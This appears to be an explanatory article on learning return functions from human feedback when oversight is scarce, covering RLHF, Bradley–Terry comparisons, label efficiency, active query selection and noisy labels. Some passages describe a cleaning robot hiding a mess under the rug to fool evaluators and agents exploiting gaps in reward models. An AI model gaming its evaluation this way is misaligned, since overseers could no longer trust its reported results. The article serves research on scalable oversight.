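# Learning return functions from human feedback when oversight is limited

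## Return functions, human feedback and scarce oversight

A return function assigns a number to a whole course of behaviour by an AI system, with higher numbers for better behaviour. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that score well. The rules of a board game supply the score, but nobody has a formula for most of the work people want from AI systems, such as cleaning an office well or writing sound software. People can often recognise good work when they see it, so developers collect human judgments of what a system did and fit a return function to them. Collecting these judgments takes time and money, and the people who make them may be wrong about what the system did. Researchers call the general problem of supervising AI systems under such conditions scalable oversight.

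### States, actions, rewards and returns

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a robot that cleans an office, which is also the example here. Suppose a candy wrapper and a mobile phone lie on the floor. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, what lies on the floor and what is already in the bin. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as binning an item or putting it on a desk. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. A *trajectory* (ξ) is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, from start to finish.

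A *reward* is a number for a single step. Say the designer gives 1 point for each item that leaves the floor and takes off 10 points if the phone goes into the bin. The *return* (G) is the number for the whole trajectory, and in the standard setting it is the sum of the rewards:

G(ξ) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

Here s and a stand for the state and action at each step. If the robot bins the wrapper and puts the phone on a desk, the return is 1 + 1 = 2. If it bins both, the return is 1 + (1 − 10) = −8. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards using a discount factor slightly below 1. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return, which is the average return over the random trajectories that policy produces.

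### Why some authors score the whole trajectory

The sum rests on the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by a goal, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) remarks, and it is easy to find goals that pose problems for it.

Suppose the robot cleans two rooms in turn, each with a red bin and a blue bin. The owner wants all the rubbish in bins of one colour but does not care which colour. If the reward for a step depends only on the room and the bin, it takes four values: *a* for red and *b* for blue in the first room, and *c* for red and *d* for blue in the second. The two trajectories with matching colours earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two with mismatched colours earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. The owner needs each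 matching total to be larger than each mismatched total, so the sum of the matching totals must exceed the sum of the mismatched totals. But both sums equal *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so no choice of numbers works. A return function over whole trajectories can represent the owner's preference by assigning 1 to a match and 0 to a mismatch.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward (one that depends only on the latest step) can express the task. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable Markov reward exists and construct it if it does.

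Enlarging the state avoids this problem. If the state records which colour the robot used in the first room, a reward for single steps works again. In the extreme case, the state contains the entire history and the designer gives all the reward at the last step, so the sum of rewards is simply a trajectory return. Rewarding single steps is therefore restrictive only when the state leaves out some of the history that people care about.

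Writing a goal as a sum of rewards assumes that the preferences behind it meet certain conditions, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates them, a Markov reward can capture someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (the usual consistency conditions of expected utility theory, such as transitivity) and a fifth axiom. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) treats the fifth as an additivity condition. When preferences violate it, each step needs a multiplier as well as a reward.

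Scoring whole trajectories removes the need for additivity but still requires the other four axioms. Every trajectory is scored on a single scale, so a person who thinks two outcomes cannot be compared has no way to express that.

A more practical reason for working with whole trajectories is that people tend to judge finished work. Someone who inspects the cleaned office judges the result as a whole rather than scoring each sweep of the broom.

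### Learning the score from people

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to deep neural networks, with simulated robots and Atari games as their test cases. In outline it goes like this:

1. Collect judgments. The current policy produces trajectories and people judge them. In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called a tie, or said that they could not compare them.
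2. Fit a reward model. This is a neural network that learns to score behaviour in such a way that its scores predict the choices people made.
3. Train the policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy until its behaviour scores well on the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues ran all three processes at the same time, collecting comparisons of new trajectories while the policy was still changing. They found that these comparisons kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

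Almost all the human labour goes into judging the agent's behaviour, though somebody also has to describe the task to the judges, which took a sentence or two in 2017. The reward model reduces the amount of judging needed, since a reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people can score. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For the rest, the policy learned from rewards the model extrapolated from that feedback. Errors in the judgments matter so much because training optimises the policy for the learned score.

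Their reward model scored single steps and added up the scores over a clip. They noted in a footnote that the reward could instead depend on the whole sequence of observations and be modeled with a recurrent network, which carries a memory along the sequence. This would be close to learning a return function directly.

The evaluators' task was also easy in the early experiments. Comparisons took three to five seconds on average, and a clip of a simulated robot falling over is hard to misunderstand.

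### Two meanings of scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues introduced scalable oversight as the problem of training a system when the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but doing so takes too many resources to repeat often. For the cleaning robot, the real objective might be how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection. That is too slow to use throughout training, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals sometimes disagree with the real objective, and a robot trained on them can learn behavior that satisfies the signals but not the objective.

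Amodei and colleagues suggested semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a research setting. The agent receives its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but the experimenter grades it on all of them. In the version they found most interesting, the agent can request the reward for whichever episodes would teach it most. In another, rewards appear at random. Learning only from the episodes with a reward is generally very slow. To do better, the agent has to find readily available proxies that predict the hard-to-obtain evaluation, and learn when each proxy is reliable. As a first experiment, they proposed simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward present in a random 10% of episodes.

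They also argued that a sparse but reliable evaluation would discourage the robot from hiding a mess under the rug, since hiding it breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. This argument depends heavily on the evaluation being reliable, and it works if someone occasionally checks under the rug.

In later usage the phrase refers mainly to a gap in ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The paper proposes studying the problem with tasks where a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the outcome at the end.

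Later work has mixed the two meanings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, although that paper's question was about expense. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both meanings, attributing the problem to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and to behaviour too complex to evaluate well. The distinction matters because a large enough budget will obtain a correct evaluation if the only obstacle is cost, but an evaluator who lacks the ability may give the wrong score however much time she has.

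### Three limits on oversight

In practice, oversight is limited in three ways: evaluators make too few judgments, spend too little time on each one, or have an incomplete or mistaken view of what the system did.

When human judgments are scarce, the reward model has to extrapolate to behaviour that nobody judged, and its scores there may be wrong. Collecting more judgments helps directly, especially if they cover kinds of behaviour that the earlier ones did not.

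A shortage of time degrades each label. Bowman and colleagues deliberately gave participants only five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help from a model, four of the five participants averaged 49% correct. The fifth scored 89%, better than the model, and was left out of the results because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. Five participants are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the gap suggests that the effect of a time limit depends heavily on who is working under it. Oversight effort therefore includes skill as well as hours. When total hours are fixed, spending longer on each judgment also means making fewer of them. Ten hours of labour allows 9,000 judgments of four seconds or ten judgments of an hour.

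*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable. It classes poor judgment of difficult tasks as a fundamental problem, because people can give bad feedback even with perfect information and extended time. Evaluators can therefore err because they lack information or because they misunderstand the information they have.

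A made-up example shows why more labels do not by themselves help with this. Suppose the robot has swept the mess under the rug, and the true return of that trajectory is −5. The evaluators see only a photograph of a clean floor, and their scores average +2, with a standard deviation of 3 between evaluators. Averaging 900 scores gives a precise estimate of the evaluators' mean score, with a standard error of 3/√900 = 0.1, but that estimate is still about 7 points above the true return. Giving evaluators more time would not help either if they can only look at the photograph.

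It could help if the evaluators had a better view, or if the developers found out what the evaluators believed when they gave their scores. A score of +2 is good evidence of how much people value a clean floor, as long as no one treats it as proof that this particular floor is clean.

Limited oversight becomes a bigger problem as AI systems improve, because people most want help where their own judgment is weakest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a "dependency trap" in which AI systems would be most useful where expert judgment is unreliable or hard to come by, yet confidence in their work there requires human judgment.

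### What it costs to check one trajectory today

AI systems now do long tasks, which adds to the pressure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, so the figure is best read as a lower bound.

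METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time needed to check the work. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR's human times are probably long as well, since the people it hires start each task with little context. Checking is also often easier than doing. If a full review takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do the work, which is a guess, a skilled reviewer would need four hours for one trajectory from a 16-hour task. In one set of robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons, which at three to five seconds each comes to less than an hour of labour. Fully reviewing both trajectories in each of 700 comparisons of 16-hour tasks would take 5,600 hours, close to three years of one person's working time.

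Automatic checks avoid much of this expense where they exist, and the tasks in METR's suite have them by design. But the checks do not catch everything. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work holistically instead of by algorithm.

METR published a newer update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on its site in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments,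 which is some evidence against simply handing the evaluator's job to another model. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and for those tasks the return function has to come from people.

There seems to be little research on the human side of oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its authors know of no work on how people could keep up with the amount of code and experiments that automated research would produce. The paper also quotes the older and newer definitions of scalable oversight side by side.

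## How many judgments a return function needs

Most reward models learn from an evaluator's picks between pairs of trajectories. A pick is not a number, so the developer needs an assumption about how returns lead to picks. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison:

P(evaluator prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂)]))

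The probability of picking one trajectory over another depends only on the difference in their returns, through the S-shaped logistic function. If two trajectories are equally good, each is picked half the time. A trajectory that is better by 1 point is picked 73% of the time, and one better by 3 points is picked 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

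Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded picks. Let P be the predicted probability that the first trajectory wins, and let y be 1 if the evaluator picked the first, 0 if she picked the second and ½ if she called a tie. The loss for one comparison is

−[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

and training minimises the sum over all comparisons. If the model gave the evaluator's actual choice a probability of 73%, the loss is 0.31. If it gave that choice only 27%, the loss is 1.31. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people slip now and then however obvious the right answer is. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, which limits the damage from a single slip.

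The formula uses only the difference in returns, so adding 100 points to every return changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Comparisons can therefore determine returns only up to an additive constant. This does no harm in training, because the constant raises the expected return of every policy equally. It does matter when judging whether a trajectory is good enough to use, since both trajectories in a pair may be bad. With language models, evaluators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, which leaves a separate unknown constant for each prompt. Comparisons do constrain the scale of the returns, because doubling all returns moves the predicted choice probabilities closer to 0 or 1, and this can be checked against the evaluators' choices.

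People may not choose the way the formula assumes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Knox and colleagues that differences in regret predict people's choices between short clips better than differences in summed reward. Regret is how far behaviour falls short of the best available. A robot carrying a wrapper towards the bin has earned no more reward so far than one carrying it away, but most people would prefer the first. Comparing whole trajectories from the same starting point largely avoids this problem because nothing is left to happen after they end. However, a single choice between two long trajectories doesn't show which steps were good.

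### The first label counts

The 2017 experiments needed very few labels by current standards. With 700 comparisons per robot task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score in all eight tasks. They used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, in less than an hour. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were less consistent. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

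Christiano and colleagues also ran the experiments with a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true score, which gives an idea of the effect of human error. In most of the robot tasks, a human label was 50% to 100% as useful as a simulated one. On the Atari games, a set of human labels often did about as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of labels further, because training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. That reasoning fails when each judgment takes a skilled person several hours. Even in the 2017 experiments, longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and beyond a certain length, the time needed to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length.

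### Returns as weighted features

It is hard to carry these counts over to another task without some idea of what drives them. The simplest theory counts unknowns. Suppose the evaluator cares about *d* properties of a trajectory, called features. The vector λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is present, and the vector R lists how much the evaluator likes or dislikes each one. The return is the weighted sum

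G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ = λ₁(ξ)R₁ + λ₂(ξ)R₂ + …

with *d* terms, so learning the return function means learning *d* weights. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, build their theory on this form. It is less restrictive than it looks. If every possible step from one state to the next counts as a feature, and its strength is the number of times it occurs, the formula gives the ordinary sum of rewards. For a language model, the features are usually the activations just before the final layer.

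Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse how fast the weights converge. Suppose that the features are known, that evaluators choose according to Bradley–Terry, and that R̂ is the set of weights that minimises the loss on n comparisons. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖R̂ − R‖_Σ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

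for some constant C. Roughly speaking, the error shrinks like √(d/n). Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and a return function with twice as many features needs about twice as many comparisons for the same error.

The subscript Σ means that the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted return differences over the pairs the evaluators saw, not the plain distance between the estimated and true weights. If no pair differed in some feature, the estimated weight on that feature could be far from its true value without adding to this error.

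The bound requires that feature vectors have length at most L, and that the weight vector has length at most B and entries that sum to zero. If the data leave some direction in feature space uncovered, the analysis needs an extra regularisation term, which loosens the bound. The quantity γ equals 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)), and it falls quickly as the possible range of returns grows. When LB is 1, 1/γ² is about 26. When LB is 3, it is about 490, so the guarantee requires 19 times as many comparisons. A wider range requires more comparisons because when one trajectory is far better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, and the pick barely indicates how much better it is.

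Zhu and colleagues extend the result to comparisons of whole trajectories, by adding up the features along each one, and to rankings of several items. Developers often split a ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for its 2022 model InstructGPT, and the estimate still converges. When there are many labels, fitting the whole ranking directly uses them more efficiently.

### Four stories for one child

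The bound leaves C unspecified, so it gives a rate but no actual label count. Lang and Forré have a small example in which one can count. The goal is to write stories that a child called Alice will enjoy. Children in this example care about exactly four features, and Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
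| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Story 2 gives R₂ + R₄ = 1 and story 4 gives 3R₂ + 2R₄ = 4. Tripling the first equation and subtracting the second gives R₄ = −1, so R₂ = 2. Stories 1 and 3 then give R₁ = −2 and R₃ = 1. Alice enjoys non-linear stories and a bit of a scare, dislikes moral lessons, and dislikes rule-breaking even more. Anyone who can measure the four features in a new story can now predict how much Alice will like it, if she perceives those features accurately.

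The example relies on numerical ratings. If Alice had only compared these four stories, no number of comparisons would have revealed her tastes. The weights (−3, 1, 0, 1) raise all four ratings by 1 point, so they predict the same comparisons as the true weights (−2, 2, 1, −1). But they describe a child who likes moral lessons, whereas Alice dislikes them. The gap between the two sets of ratings can be different for other stories, and adding a fifth story that contains only a moral lesson would be enough to tell the weights apart.

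Prior knowledge about the evaluator can replace some of the judgments. In a second version of the example, Lang and Forré drop story 3 and assume that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa, so that R₃ = −R₄. Stories 1, 2 and 4 fix the other three weights as before, and the assumption gives the fourth. Story 3's rating is R₃ + R₄, which is zero for every child who fits the assumption, so it would only be useful for testing the assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the weight on scariness will be wrong, and the error can't be detected from the other three ratings.

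### Adding noise to the ratings

Alice's ratings are exact, which real ratings never are. Suppose instead that each rating has an independent error with variance 1. This extension does not come from Lang and Forré. The estimate of R₄ is three times the rating of story 2 minus the rating of story 4, so its variance is 9 + 1 = 10. The estimate of R₁ is the rating of story 1 minus the estimate of R₄, so its variance is 1 + 10 = 11. The variance is also 11 for R₃ and 5 for R₂.

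A standard error of 0.5 means a variance of 0.25. To reach that for every weight, Alice has to rate each story 11/0.25 = 44 times, or 176 ratings in total. Assuming that her ratings are independent is optimistic, since a child who hears the same story 44 times will mostly repeat her earlier ratings.

If story 4 is replaced with a story whose only feature is a moral lesson, with the row (0, 0, 0, 1), eight ratings per story are enough, or 32 in total. The new story's rating directly estimates R₄, and the estimate of each other weight is the difference between two ratings, which has a variance of 2. The original story 4 was a poor choice because it resembles story 2. Both mix non-linear storytelling with a moral, and separating the two features requires multiplying a noisy rating by three.

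Dividing the ratings more efficiently among the original stories helps less. Giving story 2 more than half of them reduces the total from 176 to about 118.

### Choosing what to ask

Anyone can spot the weak story in a table this small, but when the features are thousands of activations inside a neural network, a program has to choose the questions. This is called active learning. The developer fits a reward model to the labels so far, generates a pool of candidate pairs, scores each pair by how useful its label would be, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the evaluators. The developer then repeats these steps with the new labels.

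One simple score is the uncertainty of the prediction, which is highest for pairs where the reward model gives each side a chance of about 50%. A label helps if the model is uncertain because it has too little data to tell which trajectory is better. But if the two trajectories are equally good, the evaluator chooses at random and the label is mostly noise.

Expected information gain separates these cases. Suppose the developer trains several reward models that all fit the existing labels. If half of them give the first trajectory a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the average prediction is 50%, and the evaluator's answer will be strong evidence against one half or the other. The expected gain is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, which here is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If all the models predict 50%, the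 gain is zero. Many systems instead use the variance of the models' predictions, which takes less computation and is also zero when the models agree.

Scoring pairs one at a time still has a weakness. Ten nearly identical pairs may all get high scores, although nine of the labels will add little once the first is in. D-optimal design, a method from the classical statistics of experiments, scores a whole batch together. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which for a linear reward model is

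I = Σ p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ

Here Δ is the difference between the feature vectors of a pair's two trajectories, p is the predicted probability that the first is preferred, and the sum runs over the pairs in the batch. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%. A pair therefore contributes most when its trajectories have very different features but evaluators find the choice hard. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare an uninformative pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

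The "D" stands for determinant, and the method picks the batch that maximizes the determinant of this matrix. According to *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the determinant is inversely proportional to the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region of weights that remain plausible given the data. The paper uses the same criterion to choose both what to show and who should judge it. If the remaining uncertainty about the weights is roughly Gaussian, the batch that gives the smallest volume also gives the largest expected information gain.

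A plausible region with a small volume can still leave individual weights uncertain. For the noisy ratings above, both sets of four stories have a determinant of exactly 1, so D-optimal design ranks them equally, even though the first needs 176 ratings and the second needs 32. The first set's plausible region is long and thin, and the individual weights vary a lot along its length. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances, which is 37 for the first set and 7 for the second, so it selects the second. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality mainly because, unlike A-optimality, it does not require inverting the matrix.

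### Experiments on language models

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round they drew 500 prompts, formed 22,500 candidate pairs of answers, selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling, and retrained the reward model. They then tested how well the model ranked new answers and how good its highest-scored answer out of 500 was. The two D-optimal methods did best and were the most stable. One accounts for the information in earlier labels, and the other uses only the new batch. The paper shows the advantage as learning curves and does not give a single figure for labels saved.

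Two findings from these experiments are easy to apply. The D-optimal methods worked better with small batches and frequent retraining, and retraining on 10,000 labels takes only minutes. Comparing answers to different prompts made labels more useful in most cases, and the method that picks the most uncertain predictions gained the most.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a much larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, their algorithm generates 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict the outcome of every possible pair. The evaluator sees the pair on which the networks disagree most, and the algorithm updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. In one example, where the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative,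 the least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral".

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this algorithm matched an offline RLHF baseline that used 200,000. Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the original policy before training begins. Query selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction, because an online version that updates just as often but compares two of the 16 answers at random also does much better than the offline baseline. The gap between the two online versions is a better measure of what query selection adds. The paper plots this gap but doesn't convert it into a number of labels.

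Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, with one million choices achieving what would otherwise take one billion. They get this figure by extending two fitted curves far beyond the data. The experiments stop at about 200,000 choices, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many. For comparison, they put the savings in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

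In both experiments, a trained reward model made the choices instead of human evaluators, and the same kind of model graded the results. Asghari and colleagues used a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, so its choices are more complex than anything the smaller model could represent. But unlike people, the simulator does not get tired or impatient. Active selection sends evaluators the pairs that are hardest to judge, and people may well make more mistakes on those, so active selection could save fewer judgments with real evaluators.

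One 2025 result does involve human experts, though the details are second-hand. Google Research (2025) lists an August post titled *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. According to Turing's *AGI Advance* (2025), a newsletter from a company that sells training services to AI developers, the method groups the data into clusters and asks experts about pairs of examples where labels disagree. It reportedly cut the examples needed for fine-tuning from 100,000 to fewer than 500 and improved agreement with experts by up to 65%. That is a reduction by a factor of about 200, so the 10,000 in the title must refer to another comparison. The figures concern fine-tuning data in general, so they are weak evidence about return functions.

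### When choosing at random does as well

Active selection does not always help. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by the disagreement among three reward models, a method they called a crude approximation, and some tasks went better when they chose pairs at random instead. Three models give a rough estimate of uncertainty, and early in training all three may be wrong in the same way. The result is from 2017 and concerns robots and Atari games, so it does not show how common the problem is with language models. The 100 networks that Asghari and colleagues use should give a better estimate, and they add well under 5% more parameters.

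A reward model may also be very uncertain about comparisons that don't matter, such as which of two terrible answers is better. A label would settle that question without improving the policy. Some algorithms try to avoid this through optimism, which means favouring answers that might turn out to be excellent. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing optimistic methods can still explore inefficiently because of how they pick the answers to compare, and proposes an algorithm that targets the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. The algorithm's guarantees cover only a simplified setting without prompts, so how many labels it would save on a real language model is an open question.

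### A good fit can still produce a bad policy

Developers want a good policy, but the measure of success so far has mostly been the accuracy of the reward model, which does not guarantee one. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a four-action problem. They construct a way of sampling comparisons for which the policy that maximises the fitted return loses at least 0.1 in expected return, however many comparisons the evaluators make.

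This and the √(d/n) rate can both hold, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose evaluators make 1,000 comparisons of cleaning routines. In 999 of them, they compare routine A with a worse routine B, and in the other, they compare A with routine C. Routine C is 1 point worse than A, so by the Bradley–Terry formula it still has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the fitted model scores C above A, the policy always chooses C, and the owner loses 1 point every time. A million comparisons would not help if only one of them included C.

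The average error is still very small. If the model misjudges the difference between A and C by 4 points, that pair contributes only 4/√1,000 = 0.13 to the root-mean-square error over the 1,000 comparisons, and 0.004 over a million. The error bound holds even though the policy has settled on the one case the model gets badly wrong.

Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The early comparisons had not covered the kinds of play the agent reached later, so the reward model captured only part of the true score.

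Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the lowest expected return consistent with the data rather than by the best estimate. Routine C, which was compared only once, gets a low score even if it won. In their four-action problem, the loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The method needs comparisons that cover the behaviour of a good policy, because otherwise it will reject good behaviour that evaluators have rarely seen. It is also hard to apply exactly to a large neural network, so developers usually approximate it by penalising the policy for moving too far from the model they started with. Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis explains why such penalties help.

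The alternative is to keep collecting comparisons while the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did in their main experiments. Evaluators then soon see routine C often enough to correct the mistake. Asghari and colleagues also do this, and they penalise the policy for moving away from a running average of its own recent versions. In their tests, earlier online algorithms collapsed after a certain number of batches, even with fresh comparisons. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

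## Dividing a budget between careful, quick and machine-made labels

Labels differ in price and quality, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide what kind to buy and which pairs to label. The same money can pay for many quick human labels, a few careful ones, or a very large number of labels from a language model, with people checking some of them.

### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose an evaluator picks the better trajectory with probability p, and her mistakes don't depend on the pair or on other evaluators' mistakes. If a vote for the better trajectory scores +1 and a vote for the worse one scores −1, her average score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, compared with 1 for a perfect evaluator. At 70% accuracy, the signal is only 0.4 of its full size. The number of labels needed to detect a signal against the same background noise grows with the inverse square of its size, so each of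 her labels counts about (2p − 1)² as much as a perfect one.

A careful label that is 95% accurate has a weight of 0.81. The table gives the number of quick labels that would match it. These figures and the prices below are illustrative, not measured.

| Accuracy of a quick label | Weight | Quick labels worth one 95% label |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01 | 81 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 20 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 5 |
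| 80% | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.3 |

Suppose the budget is $1,000 and a quick label with 70% accuracy costs $1. Spending everything on quick labels gives a total weight of 1,000 × 0.16 = 160. If careful labels cost $3 each, the budget covers 333 of them, with a total weight of 270, so they are the better buy. At $10 each, it covers only 100, with a total weight of 81, so quick labels are better. The break-even price for a careful label is about $5.

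Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, derive the same weight for yes-or-no tasks. They prove that the number of workers needed per task is proportional to 1/q, where q is the average of (2p − 1)² over the workers. Because of the square, two crowds with the same average accuracy can need different numbers of workers per task. If half the workers are always right and the other half guess, the average accuracy is 75% and q is 0.5. If every worker is right 75% of the time, q is 0.25, and each task needs about twice as many answers. To benefit from the mixed crowd, the developer has to work out who is reliable by comparing workers' answers, which a simple majority vote does not do.

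The weight also fits a result in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When random errors flip a fraction ε of the labels, the paper's bound on the policy's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). With 30% of labels flipped, that factor is 2.5. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, making up for the flips takes 2.5² = 6.25 times as many labels, which is exactly 1/0.16.

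The rule works best when labels are spread over many pairs of similar value, where each choice gives little information even if the evaluator is perfect. On a single clear-cut pair, it overestimates the value of quick labels. A majority vote among five evaluators who are each 70% accurate is right only 84% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 15 evaluators.

### Errors that do not average out

All of this assumes independent errors, but in practice evaluators share many errors, as when they all see only a photograph of the clean floor. Suppose such evaluators are always wrong on the 20% of pairs where something is hidden, and right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is still 70%, so the formula gives their labels the same value as before. But adding votes per pair can raise accuracy only to 80%, which is below the 95% accuracy of a single evaluator who lifts the rug.

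Training does not remove such errors either. A reward model learns whatever pattern the labels contain, and a consistent mistake is a pattern.

Chowdhury and colleagues correct for random label flips by changing the loss. If ε is the flip rate, they take 1 − ε times the usual loss for the recorded choice, subtract ε times the loss for the opposite choice, and divide by 1 − 2ε. On average, this equals the loss on the correct label. But the correction uses a single flip rate for all pairs, so it treats errors made because a mess was hidden from the labeler the same as accidental misclicks.

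*CompassDPO* (2026) reports tests of training methods on a safety dataset with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. Every method got worse as the rate rose, including those designed to resist noise, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive. Shared mistakes at the same rates would probably do more harm, because they push the policy in the same direction.

### Mixing cheap and expensive labels

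Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the trade-off on yes-or-no versions of standard questions about science, reading and common sense. High-quality labels were the datasets' own answers, at a notional price of $1 each. Weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters and cost $0.10 each in the main experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on the weak labels first and then on the high-quality ones.

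With a budget of $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels. Between $256 and $512, a mixture did best, and from about $1,024 it was best to spend almost all the money on good labels. The table gives the results, averaged over three tasks, for a version that puts two example questions before each new one.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that are weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 63% | all |
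| $65 | 75% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 88% | none |

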